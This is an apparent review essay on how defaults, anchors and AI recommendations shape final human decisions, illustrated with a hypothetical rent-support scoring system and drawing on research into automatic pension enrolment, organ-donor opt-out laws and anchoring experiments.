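# Defaults and anchoring when people make the final decision on an AI recommendation

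## What defaults, anchors and recommendations are, and how their influence is measured

Many AI systems now recommend an outcome and leave the final decision to a person, such as a judge, caseworker, doctor or programmer. Much of the appeal is that the person can always reject the recommendation. The question is when being able to reject it changes the outcome.

Suppose an official in a housing office opens an application for rent support that software has already processed. The screen shows "risk of false claim: 72%" and "recommended: refuse", with two buttons, accept and reject. Clicking accept follows the recommendation and turns the applicant down. To pay the applicant instead, the official must click reject and type in a reason. If she clicks neither button by the end of the day, the system sends the refusal automatically.

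The 72% is a prediction, a system's estimate of a fact, in this case whether the claim is false. "Recommended: refuse" is a recommendation, a system's statement of what to do, which a person may accept or reject. The refusal that goes out at the end of the day is a default, the outcome that takes effect if the person does nothing. An anchor is a number or option that a person sees first and that pulls her later judgments towards it. The 72% is probably the anchor here, if the official sees it before she has read the file.

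Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a choice about which predictions should lead to which actions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls this choice a normative mapping, and many mappings fit the same predictions. If the housing office tells the software to recommend refusal above 60%, an applicant at 72% gets "refuse", but with a threshold of 80% the same applicant gets "grant". Albright orders decision settings by how much they rely on the algorithm: a person with no algorithm, a person who sees predictions, a person who also sees recommendations, and a rule that decides without a person. People who see only a prediction may still treat it as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as an instruction to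 order the test, even when the software gives no such instruction.

Predictions, recommendations, anchors and defaults can each occur without the others. A pre-ticked box on a pension form is a default with no prediction behind it, and a seller's asking price is an anchor but not a recommendation. But a designer can also combine all four in one button. Suppose the first thing on an official's screen is a pre-ticked button reading "Refuse (risk 72%)", which takes effect automatically at the end of the day. If the official leaves it alone, the log entry is the same whether they agreed with the estimate, followed the advice, anchored on the 72% or left without deciding.

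### Why people go along

The simplest reason to accept a default is that it saves effort. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) divides this effort into the physical work of responding, such as filling in a form, mailing it or, here, typing a reason, and the mental work of finding out what one wants. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) draws a related point from survey research, that people learn to avoid answers that lead to extra questions. Saving effort isn't an error in itself, since spending an hour on a decision worth a few pence is a worse mistake than deciding hastily. Dinner and colleagues doubt that this justifies accepting a default for something as large as retirement savings. The housing official differs from a saver because she saves her own time, but her decision affects the applicant's rent.

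People also read a default as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, proposed that a policymaker's choice of default reveals what the policymaker thinks people should do. Following the default is sensible if whoever set it knows the subject and shares the decider's goals. The default misleads people when it doesn't reflect a view about what they should do, for example when a programmer chose "refuse" because the database needed a value in that field.

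A default can also become the reference point from which people judge a change as a gain or a loss. Most people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. If the default is "refuse", paying the applicant feels like giving up money the office had already kept. Dinner and colleagues explain the effect through memory, in an account they call Query Theory. People deciding whether to keep a default look first for reasons in its favour and then for reasons against it. The first search makes the reasons against it harder to recall, so people find more reasons for keeping the default. This looks like an error, because the official would have found more reasons for granting in the same file if the designer had made "grant" the default.

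The influence of a number is usually explained as insufficient adjustment. The official starts at 72%, thinks that high for a family with complete payslips, works her way down and stops at 60% when the file supports 40%. Researchers dispute whether people adjust in this way from numbers that others give them. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, defended the account for starting points that people come up with themselves. A rival account holds that considering a number brings to mind the facts that fit it. Simmons and colleagues, in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, treat the two accounts as complementary. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue that stopping short can be a rational use of limited time, when the next step of adjustment would take more time than the added accuracy is worth. The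 72% is also evidence, unlike a number from a roulette wheel, so the official should move some way towards it and is mistaken only if she moves too far.

Blame, by contrast, can change the official's decision without changing what she believes. If she pays a claim against the recommendation and it turns out to be false, the file will show that she overrode a warning. McLaughlin and Spiess put this into a small model. Suppose refusing an honest applicant and paying a false claim each carry a loss of 1. An official who minimises expected loss refuses when the chance of a false claim is above 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Now add a personal penalty of 2 for paying a false claim after the system recommended refusal. Her threshold drops to 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 25%. She will now refuse an applicant whose claim she thinks is 70% likely to be honest, because the 30% chance that it is false exceeds her threshold.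 Given the penalty she faces, this is the right choice for her, but the office doesn't bear that penalty and gets worse decisions.

In the same model, loss aversion also lowers an official's threshold to 25% if she feels losses three times as strongly as gains and takes the recommendation as her reference point. An observer who sees only her clicks can't tell whether she fears an inquiry or dislikes a loss. Albright tested on bail judges the idea that people who follow a recommendation bear less blame when the choice ends badly, because part of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation.

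Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the common view that a person relies on AI appropriately only if she accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Suppose the software is right in nine of every ten cases where it and the official differ, and nothing in the files helps her spot the tenth. Her best policy is then to accept its recommendation every time. She will accept some wrong refusals, which will look careless to anyone who reviews them later, but she was not careless if she had good grounds for believing the software was right that often. Without such grounds, she may be showing automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing what it missed, because one trusts the machine. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when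 following it would give better results.

### Agreement, influence and catches

An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, whatever the reason. Any office can compute this rate from its logs, and it is the figure people usually quote, but it is a weak measure of the recommendation's influence. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that when the two agree, the person and the system may have reached the same answer separately.

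A recommendation's influence is the difference between the decisions people make with it and the decisions the same people would have made without it. Research on defaults has long used a similar comparison. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) defines the default effect as the difference between what people choose when they must opt out and what they choose when they must opt in. If 90% of people keep a default, we can't tell how much it influenced them without knowing how many would have chosen that option anyway.

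Suppose two officials, Ada and Ben, each decide the same 100 cases with the recommendation on screen, and each matches it in 90. Without seeing it, Ada would have matched it in 88 cases and Ben in 55. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 2 cases for Ada and 35 for Ben, a difference that their identical agreement rates don't show.

Logs don't record what Ada and Ben would have decided alone, so researchers have to find out another way. One method is to ask for an answer first, then show the recommendation and allow a change. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the machine's answer. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) credits this measure to Kim and colleagues. If neither official ever abandoned an answer that matched the recommendation, Ada switched in 2 of her 12 initial disagreements (17%)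 and Ben in 35 of his 45 (78%). For numerical estimates, the counterpart is the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Asking first may itself change the recommendation's influence, because an official who has typed in an answer has a position to defend and no longer sees the recommendation first.

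The other method gives the same cases to a separate group with no AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to turn that comparison into a rate. If 40% of people working alone decide against what the AI recommends in some case, and only 10% of those who see the recommendation do, it has moved 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 75%. This method doesn't change how people first see the recommendation, but it yields only averages. Five people moving towards the recommendation and three moving away produce the same average as two moving towards it. Outside the laboratory, researchers depend on an office introducing recommendations for some cases and not for others, as happened with Albright's judges.

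So far it has not mattered whether the recommendations were right. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful recommendations that the person rejects. Suppose that ten of the hundred recommendations were wrong. Ada and Ben each overrode ten recommendations, which could have included all of the wrong ones or none of them, so an agreement rate of 90% is compatible with any catch rate from 0 to 100%. Say that Ada rejected two of the wrong ones and Ben nine. Because each decision has only two possible outcomes, rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right decision. The remaining calculations also assume that, deciding alone, Ada would have disagreed with the same two wrong recommendations and Ben with all ten.

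| Out of 100 cases | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the recommendation | 90 | 90 |
| Matches when deciding alone | 88 | 55 |
| Influence on agreement | 2 | 35 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of ten | 2 | 9 |
| Right decisions when deciding alone | 82 | 65 |
| Right decisions with the recommendation | 84 | 98 |

Ben stops nearly all the errors even though the recommendations moved him a great deal, while Ada, whom they hardly moved, lets eight through. She would have made the same eight mistakes without the recommendations, so those misses don't show deference. For this reason some researchers use a stricter measure, relative self-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues. It counts only cases where the recommendation was wrong and the person's first judgment was right, and measures how often the person kept that judgment. Ada did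 so in two of two cases and Ben in nine of ten, so Ada scores slightly higher. The plain catch rate is still what matters to an applicant whom the software has wrongly marked for refusal.

Guo and colleagues distinguish losses caused by following the machine too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases. If the files contain enough information to show who is right, Ada follows the machine too rarely. In eight cases she kept her own wrong answer when the recommendation was correct. Ben switched 35 times, exactly as often as an ideal decision-maker in his place would have, but he accepted one wrong recommendation and rejected one correct one.

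A recommendation's influence is the difference between the decisions the same person makes with it and without it. The effect of the right to refuse is the difference between the person's final decisions and those the software would make alone. For both officials' cases, the software alone would make 90 right decisions. Ada and Ben each changed ten outcomes by rejecting recommendations. Ada ended up with six fewer right decisions than the software alone, and Ben with eight more.

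## Pension plans that enrol employees automatically

Researchers can see the effect of a default unusually clearly in retirement saving, because an employer changes the default on a fixed date. Employees who join in the year before the change and those who join in the year after have much the same choices and pay, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the default's effect. Company records cover both groups for years, long enough to see whether the difference lasts.

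Most of the evidence comes from the 401(k), an American retirement account that employees hold through their employer. An employee chooses what share of her pay to save and which funds to put it in, and the employer deducts the money, usually before income tax. Many employers add a match, such as 50 cents for every dollar she saves, up to 6% of pay. The match often becomes fully hers, or "vests", only after a few years at the firm, and she forfeits some or all of it if she leaves sooner.

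Under traditional enrolment, a new employee who does nothing stays out of the plan. To join, she has to fill in a form or make a phone call, then choose a savings rate and funds. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs her up unless she opts out, so membership becomes the default and the employer also has to set a default savings rate and fund.

### The first few years

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that began enrolling new staff automatically in April 1998. By default, the company put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious investment that holds no shares. After 3 to 15 months at the firm, 37% of employees who had joined in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86% of those who joined in the year after. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same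 date, but Madrian and Shea found almost identical participation among earlier recruits who had and hadn't faced the full wait, so the default explains nearly all of the 49-point difference.

Most new recruits also kept the default contribution rate and fund, with 61% saving exactly 3% and holding all of it in the money market fund. About 1% of earlier staff had chosen that combination. The agreement rate here almost equals the default's influence, because hardly anyone would have picked this combination unprompted.

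Some of the people at 3% would otherwise have saved nothing, but others would have saved more. Madrian and Shea separated the two groups using the 48.5-point rise in participation under automatic enrolment and the 4.4% of earlier recruits who had chosen 3% for themselves. If the default had only drawn in people who would have stayed out, the sum of these figures, 52.9%, would have been the share of new recruits at 3%. The actual share was 65.1%, so about 12% of them were saving 3% when they would have joined anyway at some other rate, usually a higher one. Average saving among participants fell from 7.4% to 4.4% of pay. With non-participants counted as zero, the average across all staff rose only from about 2.7% (37% of 7.4) to about 3.8% (86% of 4.4).

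Madrian and Shea attributed much of this to procrastination, since an employee who wanted to leave the default had to choose among fifteen rates and nine funds. They also found evidence that people read the default as advice. The company never automatically enrolled staff it had hired before April 1998, so they had to choose a fund themselves. Among these staff, those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had joined before it. Saving effort can't explain this difference, because no default applied to them, but it fits the account that McKenzie and colleagues proposed.

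Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *For Better or for Worse*, followed this company and two others for up to four years. Participation under automatic enrolment was above 85% at all three, however long people had worked there. Between 65% and 87% of new participants started with both the default contribution rate and the default fund. At the two companies with long enough records, about 45% still had both after three years.

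The difference in participation shrank, though, because more of the people who had to sign themselves up did so over time. At one of the companies, an office equipment maker, automatic enrolment had raised the share of staff who had ever joined by almost 70 percentage points after five months, and by 28 points after four years. The default contribution rate there was 2%, which kept some people's saving low for a long time. Shortly before the four-year mark, 44% of the automatically enrolled staff were saving more than 2%, compared with 53% of those who had joined the firm under the old system.

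### Whether the default overrides a preference

Whether someone is in a pension plan doesn't show whether they want to be. The third company in *For Better or for Worse*, a food producer, also enrolled existing staff who had gone nearly two years or more without joining. Under the old system, 69% of employees had joined by their third anniversary, and enrolling the remainder raised this to 96%. Most of the people who hadn't joined on their own therefore stayed in once enrolled, so their behaviour implied opposite preferences under the two defaults.

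One way to find out what people want is to remove the default and require them to choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a financial services firm that had done this by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. Only about 5% failed to return it, perhaps because it came in a packet with forms that the law required. The firm then switched to telephone enrolment, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

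Three months after starting work, 69% of employees who had to answer by a deadline were enrolled, compared with 41% of those who had to call to enrol. The employees who had to call took 30 months to reach 69%. The gap in enrolment was 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after three and a half. The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless, since the contribution rates they chose at once were close to those that similar colleagues who had to call reached two and a half years later.

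Under the opt-in default, these employees were mostly unenrolled because they hadn't yet made a decision. To see how such a delay can persist, suppose that working out the right savings rate takes an evening that an employee values at $60, and that each month at the wrong rate costs her $20. Acting today costs $60 and acting next month costs $80, so she should act today. But if she counts all future costs at half their value, waiting appears to cost only $40, so she puts it off. Next month she faces the same comparison and puts it off again. Economists call this present bias. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the cost of acting also varies over time, which makes some waiting sensible, but present bias makes people wait too long.

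They concluded that employers should require employees to choose a savings rate when employees procrastinate badly and need very different rates. A default is better when one option suits nearly everyone, or when people know too little to choose well, so the researchers would keep a default for the investment fund.

As well as getting people to join sooner, automatic enrolment probably keeps some people in the plan who would decline if asked. When the financial services firm required employees to choose, 31% stayed out. At the insurer, only 14% of automatically enrolled staff were outside the plan, even though its match was much less generous. The two workforces differ, so the comparison is rough.

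### A default of 12%

The defaults described so far took 2% or 3% of pay, which many people might tolerate without thinking about it. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, examined a British firm that set the default at 12%, a poor choice for most of its staff. The firm added nothing to the first 12% of pay that an employee saved, then matched the next 6% pound for pound. An employee who saved 12% of the same salary two years running got no match. If she had saved 6% one year and 18% the next, she would have put in the same amount and received an extra 6% of a year's pay from the firm.

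After twelve months, 25% of employees were still at the 12% default rate. In earlier studies of plans with a 3% default, between 33% and 71% were still at the default rate after roughly a year. Among the British staff, 66% kept the default investment for the whole year, and most of those had changed their savings rate, so closer attention to their finances can't alone explain the difference. Beshears and colleagues suggest that people had some idea of how much they wanted to save but little idea of how to invest it. The default fund may also have suited many of them.

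Most employees opted out of the extreme 12% default, and those who stayed earned about a third less than one would expect from the relationship between pay and savings rates among their colleagues. Among those who opted out, lower-paid staff moved further from 12% than better-paid staff did, which suggests that 12% was not close to what lower-paid staff wanted. Beshears and colleagues conclude that low earners faced higher barriers to making a choice, such as procrastination or a lack of financial knowledge.

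This study covered a single firm and had no comparison group without the default. The 25% is therefore an agreement rate, not a measure of influence, although few people would probably have chosen 12% under that match without the default.

### Pooled results and publication bias

The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which pooled earlier experiments from many fields, also found that defaults have a large effect on average. A meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect, however, if studies that found large effects are published and studies that found little are not. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published academic work on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, with trials run by government units. The government trials showed smaller effects, and publication bias explained 60% to 70% of the difference. DellaVigna and Linos left out nudges that change a default,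 so their result is a reason for caution about pooled estimates of default effects but doesn't show how much to lower those estimates.

Publication bias is unlikely to explain the effect of automatic enrolment on participation. In the 13 field studies that Beshears and colleagues reviewed, participation rose by 26 to 91 percentage points within the first year, and the increase was still 12 to 36 points after two to five years. The weakness of this literature is that participation was never the final aim, since an employee can join a plan at 25 and have no savings in it at 35.

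### What remains after job changes and withdrawals

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the three-company study, used new data to compare 62,430 people who joined nine firms in the year after an automatic policy took effect with 55,937 who joined in the year before. It followed contributions for up to five years and converted each person's result into the constant savings rate that would have left the same balance. An employee who saves 4% of her pay for two years and cashes out half the balance when she leaves counts as having saved 2%.

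On this measure, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of pay at the four firms that introduced it alone. Two other firms already had automatic enrolment and added automatic escalation, which raises an employee's savings rate by 1% of pay each year, up to a ceiling, unless the employee opts out. Adding escalation raised saving by 0.2% of pay. (NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024) summarises an earlier draft that gave 0.3%.) Saving rose by 0.8% of pay at the three firms that introduced both together. The average gain across all nine firms was 0.6%. The researchers would have estimated 2.6%, about four times as much, if they had looked only at the first year and assumed that most people would accept escalation, as earlier work suggested.

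In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, Munnell shows that the estimate for enrolment alone falls as the calculation includes more of what happened.

| What the estimate takes into account | Gain in saving, % of pay |
|---|---|
| Savings rates in the first year, carried forward | 2.2 |
| Actual savings rates over five years | 1.8 |
| Employer's match forfeited by people who leave early | 1.5 |
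| Cash withdrawn on leaving | 0.6 |

The first drop occurs because people who had to sign themselves up then raised their savings rates faster than those who were enrolled automatically. The second occurs because Americans change jobs often, and between 43% and 90% of the staff at these firms left within five years.

Withdrawals reduce the gains from automatic enrolment the most. On average, people cashed out 42% of their balance when they left their employer. The rate was about 9 percentage points higher among those subject to automatic policies, who more often left with a small balance. Much of this money could be paid out without a decision by the employee, because the law let an employer close an account holding less than $1,000 and post a cheque unless the former employee asked for a transfer to another retirement account. Almost all the money in such accounts left the pension system.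 This rule is itself a default, and it undoes part of the saving that automatic enrolment achieved.

Employees resisted escalation more openly. When Choi and colleagues checked whether savings rates actually rose, they found that only 40% of the employees still at the five escalation firms took the first increase. In a larger set of 21 plans, 43% took the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some of those who didn't take an increase had already reached the ceiling. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Acceptance also overstates the default's influence, because most people who accepted would have raised their rates at a similar pace anyway.

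Nine firms is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people repeat the same behaviour in every later job. The extra 0.6% of pay is still a real gain, raising saving by about a fifth compared with the earlier recruits. Munnell argues that even the money people withdraw may be welcome while they are between jobs, but she also cites a British study in which extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the additional pension saving. Bloomfield, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do State “Auto-IRA” Policies Affect Household Balance Sheets?*, found that American state schemes for automatic retirement accounts were associated with larger retirement savings and bank balances, but also with more credit card debt.

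The default determined the first choice for most of these employees but had much less effect on how much they eventually saved. Employees join only once but can change their savings rate every month. At the firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, about half of the staff still there after five years had changed their rate at least twice since their fourth month. People who never act remain subject to whatever default comes next, as the owners of the small accounts found. A default should matter more when people eventually lose the chance to change their minds. An organ donor, for example, can't revise the choice when it finally takes effect.

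## Organ donor registration and the family's final say

In most countries, relatives have a say in whether a dead person's organs are donated. Under an opt-in system, a person becomes a donor only if she agreed to it while alive. Under an opt-out system, also called presumed or deemed consent, the law treats her as a willing donor unless she objected. Doctors usually ask the family under either system, and families can often refuse even when the dead person had signed up. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, point out that English law no longer makes families the decision-makers. Donation still depends on them because they supply the medical and personal history that doctors need to judge whether the organs are safe.

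The default therefore applies to a form that someone may have ignored for decades, while relatives make a separate decision at the hospital. The evidence that defaults change what the form records is much stronger than the evidence that they change how many people donate.

### How far the default moves registration

Much of the enthusiasm for opt-out laws goes back to a paper that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019), a review of research on consent laws, describes its experiment. Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 members of an online bulletin board to imagine moving to a new state. The opt-in group started as non-donors and the opt-out group as donors, and both could keep or change that status. A third group had no default and had to choose. In the opt-in group 42% ended up as donors, compared with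 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default. Changing status took one click, so saving effort explains little of the difference. The similar figures for the opt-out and no-default groups suggested that most people were willing to donate and that the opt-in default kept many of them from becoming donors.

Johnson and Goldstein found an even larger gap between countries. An average of 98% of people in seven opt-out countries counted as consenting, compared with about 15% in four opt-in countries, according to the summary in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). The 98% includes people who had never thought about donation, because opt-out countries count everyone who hasn't objected as consenting.

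The experiment was also hypothetical. Kessler and Roth (2025) tested its comparison between an opt-in form and a form that requires a yes or no by letting Massachusetts residents change their actual donor status. They also studied American states that had reworded the question. According to The Faculty Lounge's *Kessler and Roth on organ donor registration* (2025), the 37-point difference in the hypothetical experiment shrank to almost nothing in both sets of real decisions. This weakens the argument that opt-in forms keep a large majority who would say yes if asked from registering, though it doesn't test an opt-out default.

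An experiment with 4,005 British adults, which Steffel and colleagues include in their review, tested a pre-ticked box. Non-donors were 53% more likely to agree to visit the registration website when the box was already ticked than when they had to tick it themselves. Fewer than 1% of all participants then completed the registration.

Johnson and Goldstein also estimated that actual donation rates were 16% higher under opt-out, using data from 17 European countries from 1991 to 2001 and adjusting for differences such as education and transplant facilities. The share of people who counted as consenting had been more than six times as high under opt-out.

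### From the register to a donation

Most people who are willing to donate never can, because they don't die in a hospital under conditions that keep their organs usable. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for England, which switched to opt-out in 2020. An audit of 27,865 deaths in intensive care units and emergency departments in 2025 identified 5,714 potential donors. England had 1,207 deceased donors that year. Doctors ruled out some of the others on medical grounds, and 43% of the families whom staff approached said no.

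Among the potential donors whose registration status staff knew, 37% had opted in, 3% had opted out and 59% had done neither. The law treats most people in the last group as having consented, but in recent years their families have agreed to donation in fewer than half of cases.

Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado (2022), in *Differential impact of opt-in, opt-out policies on deceased organ donation rates*, worked out when the default can make a difference by itself. The dead person may have agreed, refused or expressed no wish, and the family may agree, object or have no known view, which gives nine combinations.

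| | Family agrees | Family objects | Family's view unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person had agreed** | Donation | Depends on whether the family can veto | Donation |
| **Person had refused** | No donation | No donation | No donation |
| **Person had expressed no wish** | Donation | No donation | Donation only under opt-out |

Opt-in and opt-out produce different results only in the bottom right cell, where the person left no known wish and the doctors have no answer from the family. Doctors have no answer when the person had no relatives, or when the relatives can't be reached, are too distressed to discuss it or can't agree. The uncertain case in the top row depends on whether the family has a veto, which a country can grant or withhold under either default.

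Among 1,039 potential donors in the Netherlands in 2018, when the country still had an opt-in system, the default seldom decided the outcome. In 63% of cases the person had expressed no wish. Families then agreed to donation in 16% of all cases and refused in 43%, leaving the default to decide 4%. If doctors had followed only the dead person's wishes and the default, donation could have gone ahead in 22% of cases under opt-in and 85% under opt-out. If families decide and can veto, the figures are 35% and 39%. Asking the family raises donation under opt-in because some relatives agree on behalf of people who never registered, and lowers it under opt-out because others refuse.

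In the six countries with full records, the default could determine the outcome in 0 to 4% of cases. Partial records from other countries mostly showed up to 5%, though Brazil, South Africa and one set of Swedish data were higher. Molina-Pérez and colleagues therefore put the direct effect of changing the default at 0 to 5% of opportunities for donation. The actual effect may be smaller, because doctors in some opt-out countries don't take organs when they can't reach the family, even though the law allows it.

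This calculation assumes that a new law wouldn't change anyone's answer. But the law might lead families to talk about donation or make staff more willing to raise it, and it might also provoke some people into refusing. To measure these indirect effects, researchers have to look at what happened to donation when countries changed their laws.

### Countries that switched

Dallacker and colleagues followed deceased donation in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to opt-out, with data up to 2022. Their model accounted for the pandemic and for each country's starting level and trend, because donation was already rising by about 2.7% a year. The switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds of donation, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. They also found no sign that donation began to grow faster after the switch, as it might have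 if the law needed time to work.

Five countries is a small sample. The researchers started with 39 opt-out countries, but most had switched before reliable records began, and doctors in some had already been presuming consent before the law required it. An average over five countries can also hide a success in one and a failure in another.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared the change in donation in six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with the change in 18 that kept opt-in throughout. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7%, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.70 to 3.12). Results varied widely between countries, with gains of about 5 per million in Argentina and Wales and a loss of 3 per million in England.

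The number of living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that people assume the shortage is over when they hear that everyone is now a donor. In their survey, Austrians (opt-out) were less willing than Germans (opt-in) to give an organ to a friend or stranger while alive, but equally willing to give one to a close relative.

The fall in living donors is the less certain of the two results. In University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?*, Stefan Felder objects that the model lets the law take effect before its official start, and so counts pandemic years as years under opt-out. When he removed that assumption, the fall in living donors disappeared and the rise in deceased donors became significant. *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues,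 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, covered 33 countries and stopped in 2019, before the pandemic. It also found a significant rise in deceased donors, of 2.79 per million. But it found fewer living donors too, so the pandemic may not explain all of that fall.

### Why other studies favour opt-out

Most of the older research finds more donation under opt-out. Steffel and colleagues list 21 studies that found higher consent, donation or transplants under opt-out, one that found a decrease, and four that found no clear difference. Some of the 21 measured only hypothetical consent, and five reported no statistical test, but the review also includes careful comparisons of actual donation.

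The largest of these, *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates* (2014), covered 48 countries over 13 years. After adjustment for income, hospital beds, road deaths, religion and legal tradition, opt-out countries had 14.24 deceased donors per million people, compared with 9.98 in opt-in countries. Opt-out countries had fewer living donors but transplanted more kidneys in total (28.32 per million compared with 22.43).

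This study left out every country that changed its system during those years, so it shows that countries with opt-out laws have more deceased donors, but not whether a country gains donors by switching. The two kinds of country differ in many ways besides the law. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) uses a sample of 26 countries. In that sample, 10 of the 16 opt-out countries were mostly Catholic, compared with 2 of the 10 opt-in countries, and all five common-law countries had opt-in. With so much overlap, a statistical adjustment can't cleanly separate the law's effect from that of religion or legal culture. The 2014 study tried to get round this by using legal tradition and charitable habits to isolate the law's effect, but this works only if neither affects donation except through the law.

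Studying one country over time controls for its stable characteristics but not for other changes during the same period. Spain's donation rate rose about ten years after it adopted opt-out, once it had placed transplant coordinators in hospitals. A study that ended too early would miss any contribution the law made to that rise, while a simple before-and-after comparison would count the coordinators' effect as the law's. England and the Netherlands both switched in the first months of the pandemic, so the same comparison there would include any effect of the pandemic on donation.

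The before-and-after studies give more direct evidence of what changing the default does. They suggest a small average effect that could be zero, but they don't rule out a useful gain in some countries. Even the 2014 estimate, a 43% difference, is far smaller than the gap in registration.

### What a default tells the family

When relatives have the final say, they often try to work out what the person wanted. Steffel and colleagues, who favour opt-out overall, note that under opt-out, families can't tell whether someone stayed on the register out of conviction or inertia. *Underlying Wishes and Nudged Choices* tested this and found that people treated donor status as a weaker sign of a person's wishes under an opt-out default than when the person had opted in or been required to choose. This uncertainty contributed to their decisions to veto donation.

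Suppose that 60 of every 100 people want to donate and 40 don't, and that half of each group change a default they dislike. Under opt-in, 30 people register, and their families can be sure they meant it. Under opt-out, 20 people remove themselves and 80 remain, of whom 60 are willing. A family that finds a relative still on the register can therefore be only 75% sure that he was willing, up from 60% before they checked. If families agree only when they are at least 80% sure, opt-in yields 30 donors and opt-out yields none. If families have no legal say, opt-out yields 80 donors, including 20 who didn't want to donate.

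Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026), in *Opt In?*, develop a fuller model of this kind, in which families also have their own feelings about donation and find it burdensome to overturn the default. In data from 94 countries, they found that opt-out laws were associated with more donation only where the state enforced them strictly and limited the family's veto. In their laboratory experiment, opt-in did at least as well as opt-out unless registering a wish was costly and the family had little power to object. Studies may disagree partly because "opt-out" covers laws that leave families with very different powers.

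A default can thus determine almost everything recorded on a form but have very little effect on the outcome if someone else makes a real decision later. It also leaves that person with less information, because the record no longer distinguishes people who agreed from people who did nothing.

When the Netherlands switched to an opt-out system in 2020, it asked every adult to choose and recorded those who didn't answer separately, as having "no objection". Jansen and colleagues report that families generally support donation when the person had registered a yes, but refuse in more than half of the cases marked "no objection". Being asked also led many people to refuse for themselves. When staff checked the register entries of potential donors, they found a recorded no for 16% in 2017 and 39% in 2025.

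Those refusals make one common statistic a misleading measure of the new law's success. The share of Dutch families who agreed when staff approached them rose from 42% in 2019 to 60% in 2021, but staff had stopped approaching many families of people who had registered a no. Across all potential donors, consent stayed at about 35%. The number of donors did rise, partly because more people donated after euthanasia and because new techniques made more organs usable.

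In England, the share of families agreeing to donation fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the opt-out law was unlikely to be the cause, and public opinion of the health service fell sharply over the same period. A working group on the decline has since advised staff to talk with grieving families about what their relative valued and not to bring up the law, because mentioning it may provoke resistance.

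## Machine estimates shown to the public and to doctors

Unlike a default, which takes effect when people do nothing, a machine estimate affects the outcome only if it changes someone's decision. Psychologists have measured how numbers influence people's judgments for half a century, mostly using irrelevant numbers. Machine estimates are harder to study because a good estimate should change a person's mind, so researchers have to determine both how much people changed their judgments and how much they should have.

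### Arbitrary numbers

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best-known experiment on anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune spin and were asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then gave their own estimates. The median was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

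The anchoring index measures how strong such an effect is. It is the difference between the two groups' median answers divided by the difference between their anchors, here (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors. A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any index above 0 is an error.

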